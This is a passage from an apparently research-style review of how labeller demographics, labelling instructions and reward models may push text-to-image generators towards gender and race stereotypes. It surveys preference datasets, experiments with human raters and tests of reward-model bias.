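Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Each user typed a prompt and chose between two images, and the website then replaced the rejected image with a new one. A user who kept choosing the same picture of a CEO could therefore add several pairs to the training data. Kirstain and colleagues trained on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users, an average of 133 each. A later version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026), which still uses it.

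The person choosing had also written the prompt. Someone who asked for a CEO might reject a good picture of a woman because they had imagined a man. A reward model trained on that choice would learn the assumption as if it were a judgement about quality. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that users' biases may carry over into the data.

Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user IDs. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to fit separate reward models for the 631 users who made the most choices. Researchers could also use the IDs to check whether a preference for male CEOs came from a few heavy users or from most users, but not whether those users were men.

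For ImageRewardDB, Xu, Liu and colleagues gave labellers a long guide along with machine translations of the prompts into Chinese, so the labellers probably worked mainly in that language. Candidates took a test and weren't hired if their answers differed too much from those of the researchers and other labellers. Screening like this makes the data more consistent but also selects for people who share the researchers' taste.

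The guide included an instruction to flag any image that demeaned a protected group or showed its members as superior or inferior to others. Labellers flagged none. This is weak evidence that the images were free of stereotypes, because a single picture of a male CEO doesn't demean anyone. The stereotype is visible only across many pictures, and labellers saw four to nine at a time.

Wu, Hao and colleagues asked HPDv2's labellers to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Labellers were to rank an attractive image above a badly distorted one, even if the distorted one matched the prompt better. Each of the 107,515 groups of four training images was ranked by just one labeller, an average of about 2,150 groups per person. The researchers didn't record who ranked which group, so nobody can check whether the men and women on the team chose differently. The researchers acknowledge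 that the data may reflect the biases of such a small team.

Each HPDv2 group also mixes images from different generators, and some include a real photo. If the generator with the best image quality also produced more images of women, images of women would win more often even if labellers ignored gender.

Ma and colleagues handled disagreement very differently in HPDv3. They first tested applicants on pairs that 20 professional artists had already judged, and accepted only those who got at least 16 out of 20 right. Between 9 and 19 labellers then judged each pair, and the researchers trained on pairs with a confidence score above 95%. In one published example, eight of nine labellers agreed and the score was 98%.

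This filter would discard most close calls, including most pairs in which a male and a female CEO look equally good, but it could magnify a slight preference in the pairs that remain. Suppose nine labellers each independently choose the man 55% of the time, and at least eight must agree. Only about 5% of such pairs would be kept, and the man would have won 81% of them.

The wording of the task may also matter. Pick-a-Pic told users to "Click the image you personally prefer" (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*). The same paper found that asking about taste instead of image quality made raters favour attractive faces more. None of the four datasets' published instructions tell labellers to ignore a person's gender or race when the prompt doesn't specify it, so labellers who thought a man looked more like a CEO could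 reasonably have judged his image a better match to the prompt.

Women were a slight majority in both teams whose gender balance is known, so any preference for male CEOs in those datasets can't simply be explained by a shortage of female labellers. Women can also associate leadership with men. The teams were less varied in age, and a narrow range of labellers makes a shared bias more plausible but doesn't show its size or direction. The labellers' recorded choices are better evidence, because researchers can count how often they chose pictures of men and of women.

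The datasets also overlap. Ma and colleagues trained their reward model, HPSv3, on about 1.5 million pairs. Their own team labelled at most 652,000 of these, and the rest came from HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and the choices of Midjourney users. A bias in one of the older datasets could therefore carry over into a newer reward model, even if the newer labellers didn't share it.

### What commercial developers disclose

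Commercial developers now disclose less about their training data, which Taylor and colleagues suggest may be a response to lawsuits and criticism. Stability AI was at first open about using LAION's data, but its description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". It doesn't identify the filters or the people whose ratings may have trained them.

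Some companies describe the task but say little about who the labellers were. The developers of Qwen-Image-2.0 disclosed that they told portrait raters to focus on facial attractiveness, which is more useful for studying bias than a general statement about quality. Midjourney's users made many of their choices in public on Discord, where Ma and colleagues collected them, but the demographic figures in the table cover only the team that Ma and colleagues hired, not Midjourney's users. Outsiders can test a company's images for skew, but they can't trace it back to the labellers without knowing who they were and what instructions they received.

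### Whether different groups judge images differently

Changing who labels images will affect a reward model only if groups of people judge images differently. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), mainly from Google DeepMind, tested this for harmful images. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Participants rated the harmfulness of 1,000 prompt-image pairs on a five-point scale. The resulting dataset is called DIVE.

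Harm scores differed modestly between groups. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, and for a Black rater compared with a white rater it was 0.57. Between the youngest and oldest groups, the figure was only 0.503. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find the images, the probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the ratio of agreement within each group to agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 0.98 for men, but 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. A pool of raters balanced only by gender could therefore still miss a distinctive point of view, at least on harm.

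These results don't apply directly to pictures of CEOs. The researchers chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about, which probably made disagreement look more common than it is for ordinary pictures. They also asked about harm, which is different from preference. A person can see no harm in a picture of a male CEO and also prefer it, or dislike the stereotype but choose the sharper image.

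The evidence on aesthetic taste is less direct. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings of 19 vision-language models with those of 438 people whose gender, age and education were known. When the prompt didn't specify whose taste to imitate, the models' judgements of technical quality and visual appeal were often closest to those of women, people aged 22 to 25 and people with a university education. The models' answers about emotion were also closer to women's by default, but moved closer to men's when the prompt specified a gender.

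This test evaluates AI judges rather than measuring how much people disagree. The score compares each group with the average for its category, so the closest group may be only slightly closer than average. The result still matters for the vision-language models that filter training images, because their choices may match some groups' tastes more than others'.

Neither study had people from different groups choose between equally good pictures of a man and a woman in the same job. The studies therefore can't show whether a more varied pool of labellers would choose pictures of female CEOs more often.

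### A preference for typical answers

Labellers might also favour pictures of male CEOs simply because such pictures look familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) reported a similar preference for likely answers in text, where typical wording may seem better because it is easier to read.

A simple way to model this is to add a term for typicality to the reward:

$$r(x) = q(x) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(x)$$

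Here $q(x)$ is the output's quality, $\pi_0(x)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ measures how much labellers favour typical outputs. Putting this reward into the formula for preference tuning gives

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose that pictures of CEOs differ only in gender and that the base model draws men 70% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, labellers will choose the man in about 52% of mixed pairs. If $\beta$ is also 0.1, tuning squares the odds of drawing a man, which raises the share of men to 84%. If the base model draws mostly women for a job, the same preference would increase the share of women.

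Recruiting a more varied group of labellers would do little to reduce this effect if most people like what is typical. However, typical-looking CEOs may not appeal to people in the way typical sentences do. Labellers may also get their sense of what is typical from the offices and films they know, which may not match the base model's training images.

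## Experiments on how people judge pictures of faces and jobs

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether labellers favour male CEOs by showing them pairs of equally good pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and counting their choices. The closest experiments used search results or photos of real faces, or had participants judge who looks like a manager rather than which picture is better.

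### Choosing a picture for a job

One of the closest experiments predates today's image generators. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) arranged Google's image results for 45 jobs in sets of eight, varying the number of women. People recruited online in the United States saw one set per job. They picked the photo they would use to illustrate the job in a business presentation and rated how well the whole set matched the job.

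Participants tended to pick photos of whichever gender was more common in the job. They didn't favour men in general, so in a job with equal numbers of men and women, all-male and all-female sets of images would get similar ratings. Male and female participants chose in much the same way, so hiring more female labellers might not change the result.

The size of the preference comes from a regression that predicted whether a participant would pick a given photo. The share of real workers with the same gender as the person in the photo had a coefficient of 0.928 on a log-odds scale. In a job that is 70% male, a photo of a man would therefore have $e^{0.928 \times 0.4} \approx 1.45$ times the odds of a photo of a woman, so participants choosing between the two would pick the man about 59% of the time. The 95% range is wide, from 51% to 67%. The estimate drops to about 55% after including the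 regression's other gender terms, none of which was clearly different from zero. Even 55% was enough to produce a large skew in the earlier calculation with a weak penalty.

Ratings of the whole sets followed the same pattern. For a job where 30% of workers are women, the estimates imply that replacing eight men with eight women would roughly halve the odds of a higher rating.

Photos in search results differ in more than gender. Many photos of female construction workers, for instance, were sexualised caricatures, so Kay and colleagues had other people rate how competent, attractive, professional or weird each person looked, and adjusted for those ratings. The adjustment may have removed part of the bias that matters here. Raters saw people of a job's usual gender as more competent, perhaps partly because of stereotypes, and participants were more likely to pick photos of people who looked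 competent. A labeller who chooses a male CEO because he looks more competent adds to the skew, but the 59% figure doesn't include that effect.

The paper doesn't report how many people took part in this experiment or give a separate result for CEOs. The regression for single photos had a p-value of 0.025, but it apparently didn't account for the same person making many choices, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The set ratings provide stronger evidence (p = 0.002), and their analysis did account for differences between participants.

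Kay and colleagues noted that a search engine might get higher quality ratings by exaggerating stereotypes further. Preference tuning could similarly lead an image generator to exaggerate them.

### Which mix of CEOs people want

Someone who picks a man to illustrate "CEO" may not want every CEO to be a man. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) surveyed 719 people in the United States, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 11 AI-generated images, each showing ten people in the same role, with between zero and ten women, and said which mix was appropriate. For 120 participants, the role was CEO.

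On average, these participants believed that 80% of CEOs were men, but they wanted images with about 66% men, which is close to men's actual 69% share of US chief executives. Only 5% said that most CEOs were men but preferred an even split, while another 16% preferred a majority of women. Across all the roles, men and women gave similar answers, as did people with high and low scores on a sexism questionnaire.

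Labellers who compare portraits that each show one person can't ask for a mix of men and women. If they tried to express this preference by choosing the man in 66% of pairs, they would get far more male CEOs than they wanted. Under the formula for preference tuning, a generator that started with 70% men would end up with 82% at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

A developer who asks people only about image quality can also miss their views on bias. For *BAFIS*, visitors to a website compared images of workers from two generators at a time, up to four from each, and voted separately on bias, image quality and match to the prompt. After 459 comparisons, DALL·E 3 ranked best of five generators on bias but worst on quality, while FLUX.1-dev ranked best on quality and fourth on bias. However, the generators differ in many ways, including how realistic their pictures look, so these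 votes can't show whether a worker's gender affected judgements of quality.

### Attractive faces

The evidence that a face can affect judgements of image quality is more direct. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces. The participants believed AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photos from a celebrity dataset. Some ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants also rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

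The main analysis compared only the two real photos in each set, so flaws in the generated faces couldn't affect it. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher for both fidelity (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006). Faces they found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiar faces didn't rank significantly higher, which is weak evidence against the idea that labellers choose whatever looks familiar.

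The preference for attractive faces was stronger in the group that judged aesthetics (p = 0.028). But the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. Only 47 people were split between the two instructions, so a larger study would be needed to confirm that asking about fidelity reduces the bias. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so placing a face first may have made it seem more attractive.

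A simulated leaderboard gives some idea of how often the more attractive face won, which the p-values don't show. Leaderboards such as Arena can turn votes into ratings using Elo, a chess system in which the winner of each contest takes points from the loser. Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate contests between the less attractive real photos (with an average attractiveness rating of 34) and the more attractive generated faces (68). Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished an average of about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly two-thirds of contests. When the real photos were more attractive, by 64 to 54, they led by only 12 points.

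The researchers picked these pairs to create a difference in attractiveness, so the 124 points illustrate what could happen to a leaderboard but don't measure how distorted any existing one is.

### The same preference in reward models

To test whether reward models had learned this preference, Mannering and colleagues used software to change one of 40 facial attributes at a time in 100 photos, producing 16,000 images. They scored the images with five reward models trained on preference data, along with CLIP and LAION's aesthetic predictor, and measured how closely each score followed the strength of each edit.

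| Model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlate |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic) | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy make-up (−0.33) |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |

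Many of the preference models started as copies of CLIP, so the contrast with CLIP suggests they acquired the bias from preference data. LAION's predictor is a less useful comparison because it also learned from people's ratings, although Mannering and colleagues treat it as a model without human preferences.

Editing a face to make it more attractive may also change the picture in other ways, so the researchers repeated the HPSv3 test on two sets of unedited photos. The correlation was 0.35 in both sets. This is weaker than with the edited pictures, but editing can't have caused it.

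ImageReward's lower correlation fits the result of the user study, because its labellers' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. When each image had its own detailed caption instead of "a photo of a face", the correlation disappeared for ImageReward but persisted for the other models. But the five models also differ in their training data and design, so the instructions may not explain the difference.

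### What tuning did to the faces

Mannering and colleagues then used two of these reward models to tune generators, with HPSv2.1 tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore tuning a small generator that makes only faces. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 images and used another model to estimate how attractive the faces were. The estimates trended upwards for both generators, and the faces became younger and more feminine. In the face generator, tuning often turned people who weren't white into white people.

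They also tested noise optimisation, which leaves the generator unchanged. When they used it with HPSv2.1 on 300 faces from the generator PixArt-α, most faces kept their gender, but 61 changed from male to female and only three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face as white both before and after, so this test couldn't detect a shift in race.

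The reward could even override the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images for matching their prompts, yet its score rose as the faces matched this prompt less. The model that estimated attractiveness agreed with human labels on only 81% of test photos, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a change this large.

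### From attractiveness to job stereotypes

A preference for attractive faces doesn't explain why generated CEOs are mostly men. In these tests, that preference shifted faces towards young women, while the typical generated CEO is an older man. If attractiveness were all that mattered, tuning might produce more female CEOs, though probably younger ones.

None of the prompts mentioned a job, however, and a job title may change what people look for. When Kay and colleagues' participants chose a photo to represent a job, they favoured people who looked competent and were of the job's usual gender, while rated attractiveness had no detectable effect. Labellers who compare pictures of CEOs could be influenced by both beauty, which would favour young women, and the job title, which would favour men. Instructions that stress aesthetics would probably strengthen the influence of beauty, and instructions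 that stress a match to the prompt might strengthen that of the job title.

An experiment could separate the effect of the job title from general preferences by showing two groups of labellers the same pairs of pictures, each with a man and a woman. One group would see the prompt "a CEO" and the other "a person". A general preference for one face, or for a sharper picture, would affect both groups, so if the first group chose the man more often than the second did, the job title would be the likely reason. Even in a single group, detecting a 55% preference with 80% reliability takes about 780 independent comparisons. The study would also need many different pairs, because a result from a few faces might depend on those particular people.

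### How generated images affect the people who see them

Labellers' ideas of what a CEO looks like may come partly from earlier pictures. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs. Two weeks later, the same people saw altered image search results and estimated again. Changing the results from no women to only women raised the second estimate by about 7 percentage points. People's original beliefs had a much larger influence, and the effect of the pictures may have been brief, since the researchers measured it right after people saw them.

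*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of pictures and text. Each of the 423 participants searched Google for images of jobs, news text about jobs or, in the control group, unrelated things such as apples. They then rated how strongly they associated each job with women or men, on a scale from −1 to 1. Associations were 0.06 stronger on average after image searches than in either of the other groups. Three days later, the image group still showed a stronger bias than the control group on a test of unconscious associations, but the researchers consider those results only suggestive.

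The best evidence about generated images comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States.

About half of the 100 participants saw these pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and the others saw abstract patterns called fractals. Before and after this, everyone completed 100 rounds in which they looked at photos of six real people and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had balanced the photos for age and attractiveness. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to each group.

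| Person chosen | Before AI images | After AI images | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| White woman | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Asian man | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Asian woman | 20.2 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Black man | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Black woman | 11.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

The first and third columns come close to the missing test of labellers, because they record choices between balanced photos of men and women for a well-paid job. Participants chose white men about twice as often as white women, but they chose Asian and Black women more often than Asian and Black men. Men got only about half of the choices overall, so a count by gender alone would have missed the preference for white men. However, participants were judging who was likely to hold the job, not which photo was better.

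After people saw the AI images, the share of choices that went to white men rose by almost 6 percentage points, while it fell by about 1 point in the group that saw fractals. The 95% range for this 7-point difference is roughly 1 to 13 points, so the effect could be very small. Glickman and Sharot report that they replicated the result in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task, but they don't know how long the effect lasts.

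Another of their experiments followed a bias from people to a model and back. Fifty participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and answered "sad" slightly more than half the time (the 95% range was 51% to 56%). A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers labelled 65% of new groups as sad, although only half were. People who then saw the network's answers became more likely to say "sad" as the experiment went on. Seeing other people's answers had no such effect.

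Labellers, such as those who worked on HPDv2, may see thousands of generated images, far more than the participants in these experiments saw. If most of the CEOs in those images are men, labellers might come to see a male CEO as even more typical, and the next reward model could learn this from their later choices. No one appears to have tested this with labellers, but developers who record the order of each labeller's choices could check whether the share of men chosen rises over time.

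## Tests of reward models on matched images

Reward models are much easier to test than labellers. Researchers can give a model matching pictures of a male and a female CEO, compare the scores, and repeat this with thousands of pairs. If labellers favoured men as CEOs, a reward model trained on enough of their choices should score men higher. It is harder to infer the labellers' bias from the model's scores, because the model may have inherited a preference for men from the network it was built on.

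### Scores by gender, race and job

Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched images with five models. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS learned from labellers' choices, and HPS was trained on the HPDv2 rankings. The other two were CLIP and VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the text describes.

The matched images came from three collections. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in settings such as workplaces. Each prompt named either a job ("a photo of a doctor") or a trait ("a photo of a competent person"). For every combination of model, collection and prompt, the researchers fitted a regression:

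$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \epsilon$$

Here $s$ is an image's score, in standard deviations. If $\beta_2$ is −0.3 for the prompt "CEO", pictures of women score 0.3 standard deviations lower than pictures of men. The last coefficient allows the gender gap to differ by race.

Job prompts produced the largest gender gaps, accounting for an average of 27.4 of each model's top 30 prompts. For the combined effect of race and gender, the average was 23.4. Job titles may have made up much of the full list of prompts, which would put many of them in the top 30 anyway. The gaps were clearest for CausalFace and smaller for SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because a uniform or an office in its images gives the model other evidence of the person's job.

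The score gaps also tended to follow the gender makeup of the US workforce, with male faces scoring higher for jobs held mostly by men and female faces for jobs held mostly by women. But male faces also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, while female faces did not score higher for majority-male jobs.

Differences in image quality can't easily explain the link to the workforce. The CausalFace images show only faces, so the researchers could score the same faces for every job. If the male faces were sharper or better lit, they would have an advantage for nurses as well as for CEOs. But such an advantage, combined with ordinary job stereotypes, could explain why men also scored higher in some majority-female jobs.

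Race followed a different pattern. The researchers ranked the images within each matched set by score and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward ranked White men first, White women second and Asian people last, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". A stereotype that favoured White people should lower their scores for that prompt, so this looks more like a preference for pictures of White people whatever the text. VQAScore's rankings did fit a stereotype, with White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones.

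The researchers acknowledge that some of the matched images differ in earrings, facial hair or background details as well as in race and gender. The gaps are in standard deviations, so they can't be used directly in the formula for preference tuning, which uses differences on the reward model's own scale.

### Changing the noise to raise the score

A gap between scores matters only if developers use the scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore used reward models for noise optimisation, updating the noise at each step with this rule:

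$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon_t}\big[K(\epsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\epsilon_t, p), p)\big]$$

The generator $G$ turns noise $\epsilon_t$ and prompt $p$ into a picture, and $R$ is the picture's score. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the change in the noise that would raise the quantity in brackets fastest. The step size is $\eta$, the weight of the reward is $\lambda$, and $K$ regularises the noise. The researchers took 100 steps with each of three fast generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

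The researchers wanted to start with a varied set of people, but image generators rarely produce one from neutral prompts. So they combined four races, two genders and 15 jobs, including CEO, politician, scientist and doctor. FLUX.1-dev made three reference pictures for each of the 120 combinations from prompts that named the person's race and gender. Software then searched for noise that would produce a similar person from a neutral prompt. The search took up to 400 steps and sometimes failed, so the groups had unequal numbers of images.

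The next stage used only the neutral prompt and the reward. Many of the people pictured changed race during optimisation. If the reward model judged quality alone, a picture of a Black woman as a doctor should have become a better picture of a Black woman. The table shows how often people the classifier had labelled as not White were labelled as White after optimisation.

| Reward | Changed to White |
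|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Nearly all the people who were White at the start stayed White. If 30% of a generator's CEOs weren't White, changes at these rates would reduce that share to about 3% with HPS and 19% with CLIP.

In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the reward, so that each step lowered the score. People who weren't White mostly kept their race, and with HPS and ImageReward, more people of other races were also classified as Black. The direction of the change therefore depended on the score. This makes it unlikely that any further change would have returned the generator to its usual White CEO or doctor just because the search had pushed the noise into unusual places.

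Optimising with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and optimising with CLIP turned more than 26%. Mannering and colleagues found the opposite, a shift towards young women, when they optimised faces with a different reward model and no job in the prompt.

The gender results for CEOs warrant some caution. The supplement by Abdel Magid and colleagues gives the template as "photo of a CEO sitting in {} office", with a slot for "his" or "her". It doesn't explain what filled the slot in the neutral prompts, where either pronoun would have specified a gender. The percentages also pool all 15 jobs, including nurse and secretary, so none is for CEOs alone.

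In a separate test, the prompts specified a person's gender, often their race, and an everyday situation such as holding a book or riding a bike. Optimising with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. None of these prompts named a job, but a similar effect on pictures of executives could make women look less professional without changing how many women appeared.

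All of these experiments show which changes to a particular picture raise its score. They don't show how much preference tuning would change a generator's output, because tuning works on the generator's usual mix of images and normally includes a penalty for straying from the base model.

### Skin tone on real and generated faces

The matched images are AI-generated, and a generator asked to change a person's race may change other things too. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tried to avoid this problem by editing only the lightness of the skin within a single image. Each face had seven versions, from 15 units darker to 15 units lighter on a standard scale of 0 to 100. Xu tested four scorers (LAION's aesthetic predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2) on 54 faces generated by SDXL and 210 photos of real people.

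On the generated faces, LAION's predictor appeared to be strongly biased towards darker skin. Xu simulated picking the highest-scoring of four images and compared this with picking an image at random. Selection by score made the average skin tone 26.1 degrees darker on a dermatological scale, about one step of the six-step Fitzpatrick classification of skin types. On the real faces, it made the average 0.2 degrees lighter, which is indistinguishable from zero.

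For the real photos, by contrast, LAION's predictor and PickScore gave the highest scores to the unedited photo and lower scores to both the lighter and the darker versions. Xu calls this a "fidelity preference", meaning that the scorers penalise departures from the original image rather than a particular skin tone.

To test that interpretation, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The penalty was about as large, at 0.81 times the skin penalty for LAION's predictor (95% range 0.54 to 1.19) and 1.22 times for PickScore (0.91 to 1.62). So for these two scorers, the penalty had little to do with skin. But PickScore didn't penalize every kind of alteration, since it gave higher scores to strongly blurred photos.

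The pattern did not hold for HPSv2 or ImageReward, the two models with the clearest preference for White people in the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues. ImageReward showed no clear response to changes in skin tone. HPSv2's scores hardly changed, but selecting images by those scores still made skin tone 14.3 degrees darker among the generated faces and 4.3 degrees lighter among the real ones. Very small score differences can therefore affect which images are selected. HPSv2 was the only scorer whose response varied reliably between racial groups, although each group had only about 30 photos.

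Xu argues that these results neither confirm nor refute the findings on race. Making someone's skin lighter doesn't change their hair texture or face shape, so it doesn't turn a picture of a Black person into a picture of a White person. A scorer's ratings could depend on those other features even if they don't depend on skin tone. The only prompt was "a photo", so the test isn't evidence about jobs either.

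A penalty for editing a photo is weak evidence of how a scorer would rank two unedited photos of different people. LAION's predictor could penalise every edit equally and still give one group's original photos higher scores.

Xu's results make the racial rankings from generated images less certain, since a model that consistently scores pictures of White people higher could be responding to how well the generator draws them. The link between gender gaps and the workforce is more certain, because it depends on how the same faces score for different jobs. Scoring real portraits for every job title would help settle both questions. Abdel Magid and colleagues had a suitable set in the Chicago Face Database, but used it only to classify the people in generated images.

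### A benchmark with 80 jobs

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) built *MJ-BENCH*, a benchmark for reward models that includes pictures of people in 80 jobs, chosen to cover male- and female-dominated work and high- and low-status jobs. They started with existing and generated pictures and used image-editing models to vary the person's age, race, gender, nationality and religion. A reward model scored each version separately.

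A pair of pictures passes if the two scores differ by less than a set threshold, whichever person scores higher. A model that always scored men slightly too high and one that always scored women slightly too high would therefore both get 100% if the difference stayed below the threshold.

The table compares the models' pass rates on pairs of images that differ in gender with their ability to spot flaws. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the model scored a normal picture clearly above a blurred or distorted one.

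| Model | Built from | Gender pairs that pass | Flaws detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 57.8% | 34.4% |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | CLIP | 62.0% | 69.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 55.3% | 67.3% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 31.1% | 83.8% |
| BLIP | – | 68.5% | 7.5% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 40.4% | 63.5% |

BLIP, another model trained on images and captions, has the best result on gender, but it also detected almost no flaws. A model that gave every picture the same score would pass every gender pair and be useless as a reward model. PickScore tends to give images widely different scores, so part of its poor result may reflect sensitivity to any difference, including flaws that the editing introduced. But sensitivity can't fully explain the results, because LAION's predictor detected more flaws than ImageReward and passed many more gender pairs.

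For race, 55.7% of pairs passed with HPSv2.1 and 55.5% with CLIP, yet optimising with HPS turned far more people White than optimising with CLIP did. The benchmark and the optimisation used different versions of HPS, but the results could be compatible even without that difference, because a small, consistent advantage for White people can stay below the benchmark's threshold and still add up over 100 steps of optimisation.

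Chen and colleagues also tested vision-language models as judges, and the results depended heavily on the rating scale. GPT-4o passed 26% of the pairs on one numerical scale, 67% on another, and 74% when it chose words from "extremely poor" to "outstanding". The researchers asked the models how likely the person pictured was to have the job, while also telling them to avoid stereotypes. An accurate answer would differ between men and women for most jobs, so a failed pair isn't necessarily a sign of bias in judging pictures. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced many of them.

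### Reward models for text

Reward models for chatbots also treat groups differently, but the differences by gender aren't especially large. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of nine reward models with the choices of more than 1,500 people around the world. For each group, they calculated how often a reward model preferred the same answer as the user. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, but only from 1 to 6 points for gender. Comparing the extremes exaggerates this contrast, because there were many more religious groups than gender groups, and some of those groups were small. The researchers suggest that gender gaps are smaller because men and women are more evenly represented among labellers, but they had no data on who the labellers were. They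 also asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group. Answers written as a man or a woman received similar average scores (−5.57 and −5.47), while those written as a nonbinary person scored lower (−6.02).

### The starting network and the labellers

Something other than labellers' choices could explain why reward models score men higher for mostly male jobs. Abdel Magid and colleagues report this pattern for reward models in general, and two of the five they tested, CLIP and VQAScore, were not trained on labellers' choices between images. PickScore and HPS both started as versions of CLIP, so they may have inherited its job stereotypes.

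Preference training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned earlier. The best evidence comes from text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). They used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma version did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The two language models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

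The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped closing about a third of the way through a run on roughly 77,000 preferences. In runs on another dataset, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 preferences. But a large gap remained in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their method is designed to preserve more of the original network.

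Those numbers may not apply to images. ImageReward's training data would be large enough by the same standard. But if few of its pairs compare men and women in the same job, training may have barely changed what the model had already learned about CEOs.

The preference data used for training can also affect a reward model's bias. Li and colleagues found markedly different gaps between groups in two reward models built from the same language model, Mistral-7B, but trained on different preference data. HPS and PickScore allow a similar comparison for images, because Xu lists both as based on the same size of CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS strongly favoured White people, while PickScore favoured them much less. CLIP tended to rank Black people last, whereas HPS ranked Asian people last. These differences suggest that training on HPDv2 changed how the model scores images of people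 of different races.

The figures of 89.2% for HPS and 36.2% for CLIP aren't directly comparable, though they seem to support the same conclusion. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a reward weight of 5 for HPS and 0.01 for CLIP. Because the two scores have different scales, these weights don't mean that HPS had 500 times as much influence on the images, but the two may not have had equal influence either. The researchers had also used a version of CLIP to find the starting noise, so the first images probably already had high CLIP scores, which left less room for CLIP to improve them. CLIP is the wrong baseline for ImageReward, which was built from BLIP.

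Even if training on HPDv2 did create the preference for White people, the labellers may not have had it themselves, because the image generators that made the best pictures for that dataset may also have depicted White people more often.

Comparing a reward model with its starting network shows how much training changed a bias, but not how biased the labellers were. As a rough model, suppose that $g_E$ is the advantage the starting network gives to male CEOs, $g_L$ is the advantage implied by labellers' choices, and $w$ is how far training has moved the reward model from one to the other. The reward model's advantage for men is then

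$$g_R = (1-w)\,g_E + w\,g_L$$

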